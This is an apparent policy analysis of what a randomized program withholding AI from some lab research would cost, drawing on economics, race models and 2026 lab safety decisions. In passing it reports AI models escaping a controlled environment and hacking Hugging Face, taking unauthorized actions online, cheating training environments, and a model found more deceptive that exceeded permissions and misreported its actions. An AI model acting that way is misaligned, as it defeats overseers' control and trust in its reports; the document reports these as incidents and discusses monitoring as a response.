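The third way to estimate a uses spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a lab spends efficiently, the effect of each input on research equals its share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put a at roughly 0.33.

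| Speedup (s) | Days lost, no compute limit | a = 0.55 (Redwood Research) | a = 0.33 (share of spending) | a = 0.19 (implied by Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

All the figures are for one quarter at a withheld share of 5%. Even the highest exponent roughly halves the delay. Redwood also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which withholding would not slow. Accounting for this would reduce the delay at a speedup of 4 from 1.9 days to about 1.5.

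With the exponent that Anthropic implied, a 5% program would always delay a lab by less than one day a quarter. So a lab that says compute limits are why AI has not doubled its pace has a weak case for refusing to withhold AI on the grounds that it would lose too much time.

The company-wide speedup may have risen well above Redwood's guess since the spring. METR's October figures imply that AI had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which would require a company-wide speedup of about 3.8 under Redwood's formula.

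A lab could estimate the value of *a* for itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but note that this is expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The exponent may also change as AI improves. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which is how easily one can replace the other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they estimated the elasticity from how labs changed their mix of the two in response. An elasticity above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, and one below 1 means they are complements,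 so more of one helps little without more of the other.

They got opposite answers from two models. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but about zero when they counted how many experiments near the size of its largest models a lab could run. Both estimates rest on only 27 data points and assume that research always used a third as much compute as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so even that ratio is in doubt.

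If labour and compute are substitutes, the time a lab loses to a withholding program approaches the simple formula's estimate as AI gets better. If they are complements, the loss eventually falls, because researchers with very good AI have more ideas than they can test. For example, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and both inputs mattered equally before AI, the loss from a 5% program peaks at 0.8 days a quarter, at a speedup of about 2.4, and drops to 0.3 days at a speedup of 12.

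OpenAI published some evidence that little compute sits idle when researchers cannot use the best model. On 7 August 2026, it restricted its new Astra model to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the graphics processors allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost. Researchers doing withheld tasks would probably leave little compute idle too, because their colleagues would use it. However, OpenAI measured only how the processors were allocated, and the substitute experiments may have been less useful.

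### Work that other people wait for

Compute limits make the formula too pessimistic, but it is too optimistic when people have to wait for each other's work, because it assumes that a slow task delays only the person doing it. In describing how its research works, OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can constrain the entire loop.

Suppose the example lab cannot start a training run until 20 people have each finished one of the 12-hour tasks, which take 8 hours with AI. Withheld tasks take up 5% of working time but make up only about one in 30 finished tasks, because each takes longer. Even so, there is about a 50% chance that the lottery has picked at least one of the 20, in which case everyone waits 12 hours instead of 8. The average wait is therefore 10 hours, 25% longer than without the program, although the lab as a whole has lost only 1.7% of its labour.

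The 5% ceiling doesn't apply to delays like this. A lab can avoid most of them by moving other people onto a late task or by scheduling withheld work early. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model from October 2026, shows why moving people matters. It treats research tasks as complements, so a shortage of one kind reduces the value of the others, and it assumes that the lab allocates labour and compute to get the most research done. A lottery partly prevents this allocation, because the lab cannot give its best tool to the task that is delaying the others.

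By the same reasoning, withholding AI can sometimes slow a lab less. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code. Someone who writes a program by hand may then delay the company very little, since the finished code would have waited for a reviewer anyway. But if reviewers have to work without AI, everyone's code waits longer. A lab should find out where its work queues up before it starts a lottery.

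### Whether an early delay compounds

Whitfill and Wu cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If advances in AI speed up further AI research, a delay of a few days now might grow into months.

If a lab's pace depends only on how good its current AI is, a program that slows research by 1.7% makes the lab go through the same stages 1.7% more slowly. Measured in days rather than capabilities, the lab is 6 days behind after one year and 12 days behind after two, regardless of how strongly better AI speeds up research. The delay grows because the program continues, but at a withheld share of 5% it can't grow by more than about 18 days a year.

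Feedback can make the same 6-day delay a larger gap in capability. If the lab's models gain one point a month on some index, being 6 days behind means trailing by a fifth of a point. If they gain ten points a month, it means trailing by two points. A small difference in time could thus become a large difference in power. Cunningham and colleagues list this risk among the effects of self-sustaining acceleration, by which they mean progress that keeps speeding up even when the lab adds no staff or compute.

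They also estimate how close the field is to that point. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used, and multiply three quantities:

1. How much algorithms improve for each 1% increase in research effort. They put this at about 1, since research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
2. How much research effort grows for each point that models gain on the index.
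3. How many points models gain as algorithms become more efficient, about 6.5 for each unit of growth on a logarithmic scale.

Acceleration sustains itself only if each point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimated the actual figure by spreading Anthropic's reported fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% a point. They consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, and using Redwood's figure of 1.55 instead gives less than 3%.

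By these numbers, feedback is too weak for a day's lead to keep growing in value. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Experts also disagree about what comes next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where some participants expected an explosion in capabilities and others expected an early plateau. It concludes that new data may not settle the question in advance. Leaders who take the explosive scenario seriously will therefore be very reluctant to accept a day's delay, and a calibration this rough is unlikely to change their minds.

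The delay, measured in days, will compound only if the lagging lab also ends up with fewer resources. This could happen because better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates within individual AI companies. If customers and investors move to whichever lab is ahead, a lab that slips to second place for a few days at the wrong time could lose much more than those days. But if compute arrives under contracts signed long ago, a lab that is slightly behind will get it on schedule and may catch up a little.

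Strong compute limits and strong feedback are unlikely to occur together. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if labour and compute are complements, better AI alone cannot set off an intelligence explosion unless ideas get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. A lab short of compute therefore loses little by withholding and has less reason to fear that the loss will compound. If labour can replace compute, the lab loses more by withholding, and each lost day may also matter more.

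### Costs besides lost research time

Many people dislike working without AI, and the program would ask this of people who have come to depend on it. In a February 2026 update on its second trial with open-source developers, METR reported that 30% to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another said working the old way was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

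METR asked those developers to do half their work without AI, ten times the share in the example lab. But METR thought it had failed to recruit the heaviest users of AI, and a frontier lab is full of heavy users.

The lab loses more if researchers quit over the program. At a speedup of 1.5, the program already loses the lab the output of 17 researchers. If 17 people quit and the lab takes three months to replace them, its loss over those months doubles, and some of those people will probably join a rival. This risk is higher if the program assigns whole people for three months than if it spreads the burden over everyone, because a researcher whose own speedup is 4 would get only a quarter of their usual work done for all three months.

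Extra pay could offset some of the resentment. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first trial and $50 in the second, and believes the cut contributed to their reluctance. If the example lab paid a bonus of $150 for every withheld hour, it would spend $300,000 a week, or just under $4 million a quarter. A frontier lab can spare this money much more easily than it can spare research time.

Administering the program can take more time than the lab loses by working without AI. In the example lab, researchers finish about 4,900 tasks a week and must register each one before the draw. At two minutes each, registration takes 0.4% of working time, or nearly 0.4 days a quarter. With a withheld share of 1% and a speedup of 1.5, the lab would lose less time than that to working without AI. The lab could fix this by asking only a randomly chosen group of researchers to register their tasks each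 week. Timing the work is also harder than it used to be. Some of METR's developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Publishing the results can hurt the lab. Rivals learn how much it gains from AI, and a high speedup could attract regulators' attention and weaken the lab's safety case. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. One of them combined the staff survey with an estimate of how progress responds to researchers' output. A withholding result would replace the survey figure with one that the lab could not easily explain away, and a high result might oblige it to add safeguards that take far longer than a few days. Toner and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share data on their internal use of AI because much of it is proprietary.

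### Cheaper designs and what they give up

A lab can reduce the time it loses in several ways. The table gives the days lost per quarter, calculated with the simple formula and ignoring compute limits and waiting. It assumes the newest model is 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor.

| Design | Days lost if s = 1.5 | Days lost if s = 4 | What the lab gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI withheld from 5% of work | 1.5 | 3.4 | Nothing |
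| All AI withheld from 1% of work | 0.3 | 0.7 | Separate results for teams and types of task |
| 5% of work, for three weeks in each quarter | 0.4 | 0.8 | Results for the other ten weeks |
| 5% of work, leaving out the most critical fifth of projects | 1.2 | 2.7 | Any result for the projects that matter most |
| Only the newest model withheld from 5% of work | 0.8 | 0.8 | The total speedup from AI |
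| Newest model withheld from 4%, all AI from 1% | 0.9 | 1.3 | Some precision in both results |

A smaller share is the simplest choice. The lab's loss falls in proportion to the share, f, while the margin of error grows only in proportion to 1/√f, so cutting f to a fifth of its current value makes the interval a little more than twice as wide. The overall estimate would still be good enough for an outside evaluator, but the comparison between safety research and other research, which already takes up to a year at 5%, would take about five times as long.

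Withholding AI in short bursts saves a lab no more time than continuously withholding it from a smaller share of tasks. Three weeks at 5% would yield about 500 withheld tasks and give an interval of about 1.38 to 1.63 for a true speedup of 1.5. A continuous 1% program slows the lab slightly less and is almost as precise. But people may tolerate bursts better, and METR lists shorter, more intensive experiments among its possible remedies for poor compliance. A lab can also schedule a burst away from a major training run, though it may adopt and replace a model between bursts without measuring that model's effect.

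Leaving out critical projects directly addresses the problem of people waiting for one another, but it biases the result if AI helps more or less on those projects than elsewhere. If the excluded fifth of the work has a speedup of 3 and the rest has a speedup of 1.5, the lab's overall speedup is 1.8, but the program's estimate will be 1.5. A lab that does this should list the excluded projects before each draw and publish what share of its work they represent. A narrower rule would exempt only tasks that a scheduled training run is waiting for.

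At a share of 5%, a lab that withholds only its newest model loses about 0.8 days a quarter if that model makes work 1.2 times as fast as the previous one did, since 1 − 1/1.2 is a sixth. The loss stays about the same however large the total speedup becomes, as long as each new model improves on the last by a similar amount. The lab also has to keep the old model running, which uses some compute.

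The result is only the gain over the predecessor, so the lab multiplies successive gains to get the total, and the errors build up. Five gains of 1.2 make a total of about 2.5. If each gain is accurate to within 4% or 5%, the total could be as low as about 2.25 or as high as about 2.75, even if the tasks have not changed.

The gain over the predecessor is more useful, though, for judging whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how much research effort each additional point of capability adds, and they ask for a randomized trial to measure it. In their example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. If switching to it had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would have met their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. A trial that assigned the two models at random would measure the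 gain on people's tasks, which is usually larger than the gain for research as a whole. A result well below 15% would therefore be reassuring, while a result above it would need further analysis.

The mixed design in the last row of the table lets the lab check the multiplied gains against a direct measurement of the total. At a speedup of 4, this design would set the lab back 1.3 days a quarter, less than half as much as withholding all AI from 5%.

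## Whether a lab would keep the program going alone

A lab that runs a withholding program bears the whole cost, but other labs can use the results once it publishes them. Each lab therefore has a reason to let a rival do the measuring.

Suppose two labs are racing. A lab loses 2 units of value each quarter by running a program, and each set of published results is worth 1.5 units to each lab. If one unit is the value of a day of research, a lab with a speedup of 1.8 loses about 2 units a quarter at a withheld share of 5%.

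| | Lab B runs a program | Lab B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A runs a program | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −0.5, B gets 1.5 |
| Lab A does not | A gets 1.5, B gets −0.5 | Both get 0 |

If Lab B runs a program, Lab A gets 1 by running its own and 1.5 by free-riding on Lab B's results. If Lab B doesn't, Lab A gets −0.5 by running one and 0 by doing nothing. The payoffs are the same for Lab B, so each lab is better off by 0.5 without a program, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither lab runs a program and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both ran one.

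More trust between the labs would not help here, because Lab A would still gain 0.5 by not running a program even if it were certain that Lab B would run one.

The gap is small, though. A program costs a lab 2 and returns 1.5 to it, so an extra benefit worth more than 0.5 would make running one the better choice whatever its rival did. The lab's managers might get that much from results they don't publish, such as each team's speedup. The program might also cost less than 1.5, or customers, regulators and job applicants might reward the lab for running one. They would have to keep rewarding it every quarter, because a lab that has already been praised for announcing a program saves money by ending it.

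The lab has most control over how much research time the program loses. At a speedup of 1.8, withholding AI from 1% of the work loses only 0.4 days of research a quarter. If the less precise results were worth 1 day of research to the lab instead of 1.5, running the program alone would leave it 0.6 days ahead. But these values are invented, and the real ones could be much lower, since a lab's leaders have fairly little use for the results. If the results were worth only 0.3 days, even the 1% program would lose more than it gained, before counting the time spent registering tasks and the resentment of staff.

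The example also assumes that a second set of results is worth as much as the first. The table shows what happens if it is worth more or less.

| Version of the example | Alone | Both | Free-riding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Neither lab runs a program |
| Cost falls by 1, or the lab's own benefit rises by 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Both run one |
| Having both sets of results is worth an extra 1 to each lab | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Each runs one if it expects the other to |
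| Cost falls to 1, and a second set is worth only 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | One runs a program, and each wants it to be the other |

The third version could apply if investors or regulators wanted to compare labs. The last version could apply if the labs used similar tools and mainly wanted to know roughly how much AI helps. In that case, even a program cheap enough for one lab to run alone may not start, because each lab waits for the other to start one.

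### What models of AI races imply

In the two-lab example, the cost of a delay is simply given. Two well-known models explain where that cost comes from.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

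If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. It sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e. When e is 1, meaning that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one with a lead of 0.1 chooses 0.1. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when a rival is close.

By this logic, a leading lab could run a withholding program and stay ahead whenever its lead was longer than the delay. But every other precaution would need the same few days, and the lab would usually choose one of those instead, because a measurement reduces the risk of disaster only if someone acts on it. A lab that is ten days ahead would probably rather use those days to test its model or secure its computers.

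The model also helps estimate how much a small delay matters when labs don't know who is ahead. If capability is measured in days of progress and two labs are equally likely to win, giving up 2 days lowers a lab's chance of winning by roughly 2/µ.

| Range of possible capability (µ) | Chance of winning with no delay | After one quarter (2 days) | After one year (8 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 50% | 49% | 46% |
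| 20 days | 50% | 40.5% | 18% |

A small, steady slowdown hardly affects who wins if the labs could be many months apart. But if they are certain to be within three weeks of each other, a year of the program turns an even race into a likely defeat, provided the rival does not slow down and the race ends at that point. Leaders would be most tempted to stop the program in a race this close. Instead of stopping, a lab could cut the withheld share to 1%, which would reduce the delay over that year to less than two days.

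Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, the risk of disaster for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is behind or only just ahead has more reason to cut precautions than one that doesn't know where it stands.

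This result is awkward for a withholding program, which exists to produce information about how fast a lab can work. But a published speedup is only a weak guide to capability, and the pattern has exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

Enmity also changes the two-lab example. Suppose each lab counts half of its rival's gain as a loss to itself. Publishing gives the rival 1.5, which the publishing lab counts as a further loss of 0.75, so the gap grows from 0.5 to 1.25. If the lab keeps the results to itself, the gap stays at 0.5. A close race is therefore a stronger reason to stop publishing than to stop measuring, and a lab might well continue the program in secret, where outside evaluators and forecasters could not use the results.

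This model's biggest weakness here is that it has a single finish line. Frontier labs release new models every few months, and a lab that comes second in one round can lead in the next. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) allow for a race that never ends, in which companies compete to stay ahead. They assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, several competitors and no entrenched leader. They also admit that the advantage may not exist, since a later company can learn from the front-runner's research and from how the market responds.

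In their model, a company "cooperates" if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level. It does so when cooperating has the higher expected value, given the probability p that the other company cooperates. Five things make this more likely:

- the company trusts the other to cooperate, so p is high
- both gain a lot if both cooperate
- a company that cooperates alone loses little
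- a company that lets the other cooperate alone gains little
- both do badly if neither cooperates.

In the original two-lab example, a lab's best choice doesn't depend on p, the probability it assigns to its rival running a program. It does depend on p if having both sets of results is worth an extra 1 to each lab. Running a program is then worth 2p − 0.5(1 − p) and not running one is worth 1.5p, so a lab should run one if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Repeated rounds would make cooperation easier, though that helps an agreement between labs more than a lab acting alone.

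Askell and her co-authors expect front-runners to cooperate less when they are close together, because each gains more by not reciprocating. They ask why drug companies, which profit from being early to market, don't compete by abandoning safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries pay for their own safety failures.

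These pressures do little to sustain a withholding program. A lab without one isn't selling an obviously more dangerous product, so customers have no reason to leave and nobody has grounds to sue. A lab would need other motives to run a program alone. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, but say they don't find this realistic. In the example, a lab might run the program alone if its leaders cared even slightly about outsiders. If the results were worth 11 to everyone outside the two labs, counting 5% of that would add 0.55 to the lab's own benefit, just enough to make the program worthwhile.

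### What labs gave up for safety in 2026

These models predict that labs in a close race will avoid spending time on safety, but the leading labs spent a good deal of time on it in 2026.

In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no estimate of either. Smaller training runs continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large paused run on 28 August, more than five weeks after it discovered the attack.

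OpenAI also slowed work on Astra itself because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause training under certain conditions.

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI stopped in July without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. Anthropic disclosed a pause only at the end of August, becoming the second leading lab to do so (Nolan, 2026). Its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. For several weeks, Anthropic paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which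 are simulated tasks used to train models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of this training had resumed before the company announced the pause.

Anthropic had accepted a longer delay before any of these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says staff were creating training environments faster than they could check them. Models were learning to cheat in some environments, and the company had accidentally trained on its models' private reasoning in others. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems.

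In the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards. If the engineers were away from their usual work for a full quarter, Anthropic lost the usual output of about 150 people for that quarter, while the 5% program in the example lab loses the output of about 17. By this measure, the reassignment displaced as much work as about nine quarters of the program would, although delaying a product feature is not the same as delaying research in a race.

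OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October but found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

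The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes the cancellation as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision shows that OpenAI will forgo revenue and publicity, since the news came a day before its annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would slow its research, because a lab can shelve a product and still use what it learned from building it. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to cancel, since customers might have punished it for selling an agent that misreported its own actions.

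A different decision in September affected research more directly. Mint reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools until it had taken further precautions. This was its second major pause in about two months.

### The argument that stopping alone hands over the lead

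The labs that paused have also argued against pausing alone. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that one lab could pause immediately but would achieve much less than several labs pausing together, because "it would change who the front-runner is". They add that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

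OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). By this argument, a lab that slowed down would delay its defences as well as its products. Kahn calls the argument circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and warns that no lab can responsibly scale at full speed for much longer.

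Both arguments are much weaker against a withholding program than against a pause. A lab that stops for six months will very likely lose its lead, but one that withholds AI from 5% of its work loses at most about 18 days a year. The program alone could erase only a lead shorter than that. A pause by one lab also does little to slow the whole field, whereas results from one lab's withholding program are useful to evaluators and forecasters even if no other lab publishes any.

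The labs themselves treat some delays as compatible with staying in the race. Anthropic published its argument after it had frozen its training environments for a month, and paused some of them again later that summer. Anthropic distinguishes between pacing across the field, which requires coordination, and pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. A withholding program is the second kind, because a lab can start one without asking anyone. But a lab that wants to refuse can still use the argument about the lead, and outsiders who can't see how close its rivals are will find it hard to answer.

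### Whether temporary costs predict permanent ones

Labs sometimes accepted delays of weeks in 2026, but they might not accept a two-day delay every quarter indefinitely.

Most of the delays benefited the labs directly. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had reason to fear that continuing as before would lead to another break-in, more damage to its reputation and more attention from regulators. Anthropic's freeze removed faulty training tasks, which should also have improved its models. In the two-lab example's terms, these measures had a high private value, so a lab would take them whatever its rivals did. A withholding program, by contrast, prevents no break-ins and mostly benefits people outside the lab.

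The delays were also temporary. Anthropic set strict exit criteria for its reassigned teams, and most of the teams had met them by early summer. OpenAI restarted its large run once it had new safety and security requirements in place. Managers can defend a sacrifice more easily when they can tell staff what will end it, which they can't do for a standing program.

A lab can also start a pause with one decision, but it has to keep a standing program going through every budget round, new model and change of leadership. If the lab has a 90% chance of continuing the program each quarter, the program has a 28% chance of lasting three years. At 97% a quarter, the chance is 69%.

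The delays may have set the labs back less than they appear to. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, other models took up about 85% of the processors that Astra-class models lost. This raised the other models' allocation by only 17.2%, which implies that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. It also implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers reported finding other uses for the compute. Anthropic's staff used the April freeze to test and repair the environments they had built.

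When a lab announces that it has stopped some work, it may have lost far less than that work was worth, because other work took its place. Until someone estimates how much less valuable the substitute work was, these pauses are weak evidence of how much research a lab will give up.

The same flexibility would undermine a withholding program. Suppose the lottery assigns a task to be done by hand, and the researcher puts it off and uses AI on something else. The lab loses less time but doesn't get the measurement. To get a valid estimate of the speedup, it has to prevent the kind of substitution that kept the August restriction from costing much time.

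The best precedent is OpenAI's monitoring requirement, which has no announced end. In August, OpenAI began requiring automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI accepted this large demand on its computing power during a race, even though computing power limits research.

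OpenAI's monitoring does not show that a lab would keep a withholding program. The monitoring followed an incident and protects OpenAI from the next one, and engineers can make it cheaper without making it less useful. If OpenAI still pays for it after a year or two without a serious incident, that will be better evidence that labs can sustain safety costs.

### Permanent customer holdouts

Some companies already run something close to a standing withholding program, but on their customers. They withhold certain features, messages or advertisements from a randomly chosen holdout group and compare that group with everyone else. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, studied one at Facebook, where a random 0.5% of users never see ads. The experiment had been running for nine years in a market where companies compete strongly for people's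 attention.

If the members of such a holdout group are typical users, Facebook gives up about 0.5% of its advertising revenue, which would be $500 million a year for a company with $100 billion in annual advertising revenue. But the loss is financial and proportional to the group's size. The other 99.5% of users see ads as usual, and no engineer has to wait for someone in the holdout group to finish anything.

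The company also keeps most of the benefit. It can use the comparison to learn whether ads drive people away over several years, which a test lasting a few weeks would miss, and then decide how many ads to show. Competitors learn nothing unless the company publishes the results. In the two-lab example, this is the case with a low cost and a high private value, so the company would keep the group even if no rival had one.

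A small share is sufficient when the total is large. In a service with a billion users, 0.5% is five million people, enough to detect very small effects. In the example lab, 0.5% is the work of five researchers, and three months of data would give a range of about 1.3 to 1.7 for a true speedup of 1.5.

Customers are also much easier to experiment on than employees. Software assigns them automatically, and most never find out. Facebook's group went without ads, which many people dislike, while a researcher without AI loses a tool they value. The researcher can also ask for an exemption from a manager who may depend on them having AI that week, whereas no manager at Facebook depends on a particular user seeing ads.

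Holdouts that withhold new features are harder to maintain. The holdout group falls further behind with every release, and engineers have to keep old versions of the software working. Companies can give the group the new features after some months and choose a new group, but then they can no longer measure the total effect. A lab that withholds only its newest model has the same problem.

A lab can copy some of what makes customer holdouts last. It can keep the withheld share near 1%, have software assign people and record the results, and give managers results they will use when they set budgets. But it can't make the people in the group as indifferent to the experiment as customers are. A lab's researchers and their managers in effect have to agree to the experiment again every quarter, which Facebook's users don't have to do.

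## Making the program an obligation through safety frameworks and law

If a rule required the program, managers would not have to reapprove it every quarter, and anyone who wanted to end it would first have to change the rule. A lab can write such a rule into its safety framework, or a legislature can pass one. As of December 4, 2026, no framework or statute appears to require a withholding program. But the leading labs' frameworks already contain thresholds that depend on how much AI speeds up research, and California can fine a large lab for breaking its own published framework.

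### The thresholds in the labs' frameworks

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set its threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The company clarified the definition in version 3.1, and in practice it has used the first meaning. In April 2026 its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but Anthropic still placed itself below the threshold.

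OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" level when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with what researchers had in 2024. The "Critical" level is fully automated research. One sign is that developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months.

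The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The first applies when using AI makes progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The second applies when AI could replace, at a similar cost, any Google team that works on improving AI. Since the framework doesn't define "substantially" with a number, no measured speedup could prove that Google had reached the first level.

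None of the three companies committed to a randomized comparison. Such a comparison would be most informative about OpenAI's High level, which concerns the help researchers get. Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's Critical level concern the pace of progress, so the measured speedup has to be converted into a change in pace using the exponent *a* from the earlier sections. If a speedup of *s* multiplies the pace by *s*ᵃ, doubling the pace takes a speedup of 2 to the power 1/*a*.

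| Exponent (a) | Speedup needed to double the pace | Speedup needed for five times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (top of Redwood Research's range) | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.55 (Redwood's own estimate) | 3.5 | 19 |
| 0.33 (share of spending) | 8.2 | 130 |
| 0.19 (implied by Anthropic) | 38 | 4,800 |

A lab that measured a speedup of 4 would have crossed Anthropic's threshold under Redwood's exponent but would be far below it under Anthropic's. For the withholding result to count, a framework would therefore have to set the exponent in advance, or at least specify how the lab must estimate it. Otherwise the lab could accept the measurement and still claim to be below the threshold by choosing a lower exponent *a*.

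### What Anthropic offered as evidence

When a framework lets a lab choose its evidence, the lab can choose something weak. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR considered the survey poor evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

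The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 49%.

Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic then sent direct messages to only those five, and reported afterwards that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR wrote that the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% after the follow-up and one missing answer. METR saw only summaries of the messages and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. The survey's title also named the safety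 level it was meant to rule out, and the questions in its key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of science. Evaluators have no record of public use for models that a lab uses only internally, and those models matter most for acceleration.

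METR also objected that Anthropic was asking about the wrong thing. AI could carry out all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction of the research, and progress might then speed up enormously without any researcher losing their job. A withholding program would detect this kind of partial automation, though it could not show whether a model could replace a researcher outright. METR recommended an answer option below 1%, a larger sample, neutral wording, and figures on algorithmic efficiency and research spending, but it did not ask Anthropic to run a randomized trial on its own staff.

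The review was slow compared with model development. METR began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

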